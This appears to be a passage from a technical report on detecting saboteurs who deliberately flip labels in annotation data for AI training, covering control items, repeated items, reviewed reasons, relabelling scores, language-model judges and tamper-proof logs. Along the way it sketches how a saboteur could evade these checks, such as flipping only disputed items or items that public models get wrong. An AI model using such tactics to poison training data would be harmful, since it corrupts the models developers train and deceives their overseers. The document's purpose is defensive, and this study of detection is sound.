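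Random assignment also makes annotators' records comparable, because nobody gets an unusually hard batch except by chance. But if 200 people label 500 items each, with three labels per item, any two of them share only about five items, which is far too few to show that they are copying each other. Having everyone label the same block of 50 items would use a tenth of the labels and give every pair 50 items in common, although accomplices who compared notes would recognise the block.

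### Control items with known answers

A control item is one whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary work. Controls measure an annotator's deviation rate without relying on the other annotators, who might be colluding.

The number needed depends on how often honest people get controls wrong. Suppose they miss 2%, and the developer tests 200 annotators strictly enough to keep the chance of accusing even one honest person at or below 5%. To catch a blind flipper about 90% of the time, each annotator has to answer roughly this many:

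| Share of labels the annotator flips | Controls needed | Failures that lead to an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 6 |
| 10% | 120 | 10 |
| 5% | 340 | 18 |
| 3% | 800 | 32 |

Someone who labels 500 items could reasonably answer 42 controls, but not 800. Controls also need clear answers, because if honest people got 25% of them wrong, exposing someone who flips 20% of labels would take about 450 controls.

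The calculation uses the same error rate for every honest annotator, which is optimistic. An honest but slightly careless annotator who misses 5% of controls would fail at least six of 42 about one time in 60, so the developer should investigate before accusing anyone.

Real projects use too few controls to catch annotators who flip labels only occasionally. In GENIE's evaluations, 10% of the examples were controls, half with a positive answer and half with a negative one. GENIE scores the two halves separately, which helps to expose someone who always errs in one direction. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) describes a project in which at least a fifth of each person's judgments were on controls, and gives 20% as an example of the failure rate that leads to removal. Someone who flipped 10% of their labels would fail about 12 controls in 100 and would almost never be removed.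 The project also alerted people when they failed a control, which teaches honest annotators what the task requires but also shows a saboteur which items are controls.

Controls have to look like ordinary items, since a saboteur who recognises them will answer them honestly. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two kinds of control on 90 annotators who compared chatbot replies. Some were real comparisons with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Failing a real comparison predicted poor work on the other items better than failing an instruction did.

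To find clear comparisons, they took the pairs that a reward model was most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, human labels matched the model's prediction for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. They suggest that experts then check the selected pairs, which matters even more if the reward model might have learned from flipped labels. However, controls that include only clear comparisons can't catch a saboteur who flips only close ones.

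In Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator who wants a bonus puts in just enough effort to be likely to pass the test, so extra controls help much less than ordinary statistics would predict. Similarly, a saboteur who knows the pass mark can flip as many labels as possible while still passing.

Accomplices, or one person with several accounts, can find controls by looking for items that keep reappearing. If all 200 annotators in the example above answered the same 42 controls, any two accounts would share those 42 and only about five ordinary items. If the developer drew each person's 42 from a pool of 2,000, two accounts would share about one control on average, so most of the items they shared would be ordinary. But someone would have to establish 2,000 answers. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that this takes expensive experts, and that a small set of controls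 gives inaccurate estimates of each worker. Controls also take up annotators' time. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study how to divide a limited number of answers between controls and the items that need labels in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*.

General controls are nearly useless against someone who flips labels on only one topic. Suppose 1% of the items concern a particular company, and a saboteur flips exactly those labels. A random set of 42 controls has a 66% chance of containing no item about the company, and if it does contain any, the saboteur will probably fail only one or two.

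Controls on the right topic would expose this person quickly. The saboteur has a 94% chance of failing all of three controls about the company, whereas an honest annotator who misses 2% at random has a chance of about one in 125,000. But the developer has to guess the topic, and covering 100 topics with three controls each would take 300 controls per person. The answers must also be beyond dispute, because an honest annotator with strong views about the company could fail all three as well.

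### Asking again, and asking for reasons

Controls don't show why someone deviates on ordinary items. The repeat test described earlier, in which annotators relabel some items after they have had time to forget them, can help. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend two related checks. Rewording an item without changing its meaning can expose opinions formed on the spot, and randomising the order of the options can expose people who settle for the first acceptable answer. They argue that even small repeated subsets are useful, so repeats can add as little as a few percent more labels.

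None of these checks can detect a steady difference of interpretation, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will label consistently. Detecting that requires either several items that test the same idea, with data on who answered them, or interviews in which annotators explain how they read the criteria.

Repeating items can catch a saboteur who flips labels at random. Someone who flips 20% of two-way choices, and is otherwise consistent, will contradict themselves on 32% of repeated items. In the rating data described earlier, though, honest people contradicted themselves on 20% to 29% of comparisons, so the saboteur might not stand out. A saboteur who follows a rule, such as favouring one company, won't contradict themselves.

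Written reasons provide different evidence. VariErr's annotators explained their labels and later reviewed the explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round of 500 items and 15 on the second, so the review added almost 60% to the time spent labelling and writing reasons.

The review worked better than collecting more labels and needed fewer people. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels in two ways to find those later rejected by the same annotators who had given them. Ranking by how often the other three annotators approved of the reasons for a label gave an average precision of 46.5%. Ranking by how many of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label gave 32.5%, and random ranking gave 14.7%.

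| Origin of a deviating label | Same item, asked again | Author's review | Other people's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes | Usually rejects it | Usually reject it |
| Unstable opinion | May change | Either | Mixed |
| Steady difference of interpretation | Stays the same | Accepts it | Some accept it |
| Deliberate flip | Whatever the saboteur chooses | Can accept it | Depends on the reason given |

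A saboteur will want to defend a false label, and on a disputed item the defence can be convincing. For "the bird in a cage that can talk", a saboteur can write that "that can talk" describes the cage, just as an honest dissenter would. On a clear item the saboteur has no good reason to give, so honest reviewers will probably reject the defence. A review round therefore pushes saboteurs towards disputed items, where, as calculated earlier, they can do only limited damage to the model's overall accuracy. The developer also has to assign reviewers at random, or accomplices will approve each other's reasons.

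### Where to spend a relabelling budget

Most projects can't afford three labels for every item. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes labelling 10,000 items once and then collecting two more labels for the 1,000 items whose labels look most likely to be wrong. This takes 12,000 labels instead of 30,000, but the project has to choose which 1,000 items to relabel.

It is tempting to choose the items on which annotators or models disagree most. For finding flips, this is a mistake, because a deviation on a disputed item is weak evidence and a few new labels won't settle the matter. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, use a score that favours surprising labels instead:

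score = −log(probability of the recorded label) − entropy

The first term is a trained model's loss on the label, and subtracting the entropy lowers the score of items the model is undecided about. Suppose the model is 98% sure that a clear photograph shows a cat, but someone labels it "dog". The score is 3.91 − 0.10 = 3.81. For a blurry photograph that the model rates 60% cat and 40% dog, a "dog" label scores 0.92 − 0.67 ≈ 0.24. This score would send the clear photograph for relabelling first, whereas ranking by disagreement would send the blurry one first.

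The difference is large in the two-group dataset from earlier, where an attacker blindly flips 1% of the labels on both easy and hard items. Suppose the analyst can identify the deviating labels and has money for two new labels on each of 2,368 items. That covers every deviation on the easy items, or 29% of those on the hard ones:

| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Deviating labels checked | 2,368 | 2,368 |
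| Flips among them | 784 | 35 |
| Flips that both new labels contradict | 753 | 13 |

Spending the same money on new labels for easy items corrects almost 60 times as many flips. A correction doesn't prove that anyone flipped the original label deliberately, since the new labels also contradict about 1,520 honest mistakes on those items. But the new labels are strong evidence that the items are easy, so the analyst can then check whether a few annotators account for a disproportionate share of the deviations.

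In simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, Bernhardt and colleagues corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as random relabelling did. They drew the new labels from the distribution of real annotators' answers, but didn't simulate saboteurs among the relabellers.

New labels should come from people with no connection to the original annotators. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) suggests that asking the same annotator again can reduce errors about as well as asking several people. That may hold for random mistakes, but a saboteur can repeat the false label. Relying on one trusted person is also risky. In tests with real crowd workers, *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods that relabelled an item several times tended to beat those using a single best annotator.

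The analyst should also spend part of the budget on relabeling randomly chosen items, because a model trained on suspect labels may assign high probability to the flipped labels. Larson and Leach note that automatic methods of this kind assume label errors are rare. In the earlier example of a concentrated attack on 2,500 similar items, a random sample of 1,000 items from the whole dataset would include about 25 from that cluster. Fresh labels would contradict about ten of those 25 recorded labels, compared with only about one in 25 on other easy items.

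### Language models as second annotators

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* that labels from language models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than new human labels. They had four models relabel samples from four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with its source. The models' combined answer differed from the original label on 18% to 39% of items. Two experts reviewed these disagreements without seeing either label and concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels in each sample were wrong. In disagreements where the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time.

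Two studies used language models to direct human reviewers. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) checked translations of English sentences into formal logic and found that about 42% were wrong in each dataset. By reviewing the translations that a model had rejected, people could bring a dataset to 90% accuracy after checking fewer than 20% of the items, whereas unguided review would have required checking more than 76%. In *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court decisions, people re-examined the labels that a GPT model had flagged, which reduced the number of mislabelled sentences by nearly a fifth.

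These datasets contained a lot of errors, which makes a detector look precise. The model in the logic study also rejected about 3% of the correct translations. If only 1% of labels were wrong, all of them flips, and a model caught every flip but also rejected 3% of the correct labels, only about a quarter of the labels it rejected would be flips.

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, that chose the better of two replies. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

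n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

More capable models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. On a second set, about safety, they averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was 68% accurate.

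Using judge models from different companies may not stop them from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one company as across several. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. It lists unstated labelling conventions and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, so some of these "errors" may reflect something the raters knew that none of the models accounted for.

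If three models all contradict an annotator, it makes sense to send the item to a new person, but the disagreement is a poor reason to accuse the annotator. An attacker can run the same public models, find the items they get wrong, and flip those labels in the direction the models favour. Annotators who secretly use a language model will also agree with the checking models, even on their mistakes, which makes honest people who think independently look worse. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the models are and which mistakes they share. In their tests, 100 examples were enough to choose between voting methods.

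### Records to keep

These measures are of little use if the developer stores only the winning label, because most of the tests depend on the dissenting labels that a majority vote discards. The record should include every individual label, a pseudonym for the person who gave it, and the supplier that person works for. Each person's pseudonym should stay the same throughout the project, and if several suppliers turn out to have used the same person, the pseudonyms should match.

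Start and finish times help distinguish careless clicking from deliberate choices, and they let an analyst check whether a run of deviations began on a particular day. Chew and colleagues recommend recording time on task and the context of each session to separate a person's habits from passing effects such as fatigue. The record should also include the version of the instructions, because a change in the rules can look like an attack. For example, if new guidelines stop counting quoted insults as toxic, honest annotators will suddenly give many labels that deviate from the old reference. For preference data, the record should also show which reply appeared first.

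The developer should copy each label, as it arrives, to a log that nobody can edit and that is kept outside the labelling tool. If an intruder or insider later overwrites labels in the main database, comparing it with the log will reveal every changed label, including those on the most disputed items, without statistical analysis. This comparison won't detect false labels that an annotator entered originally.
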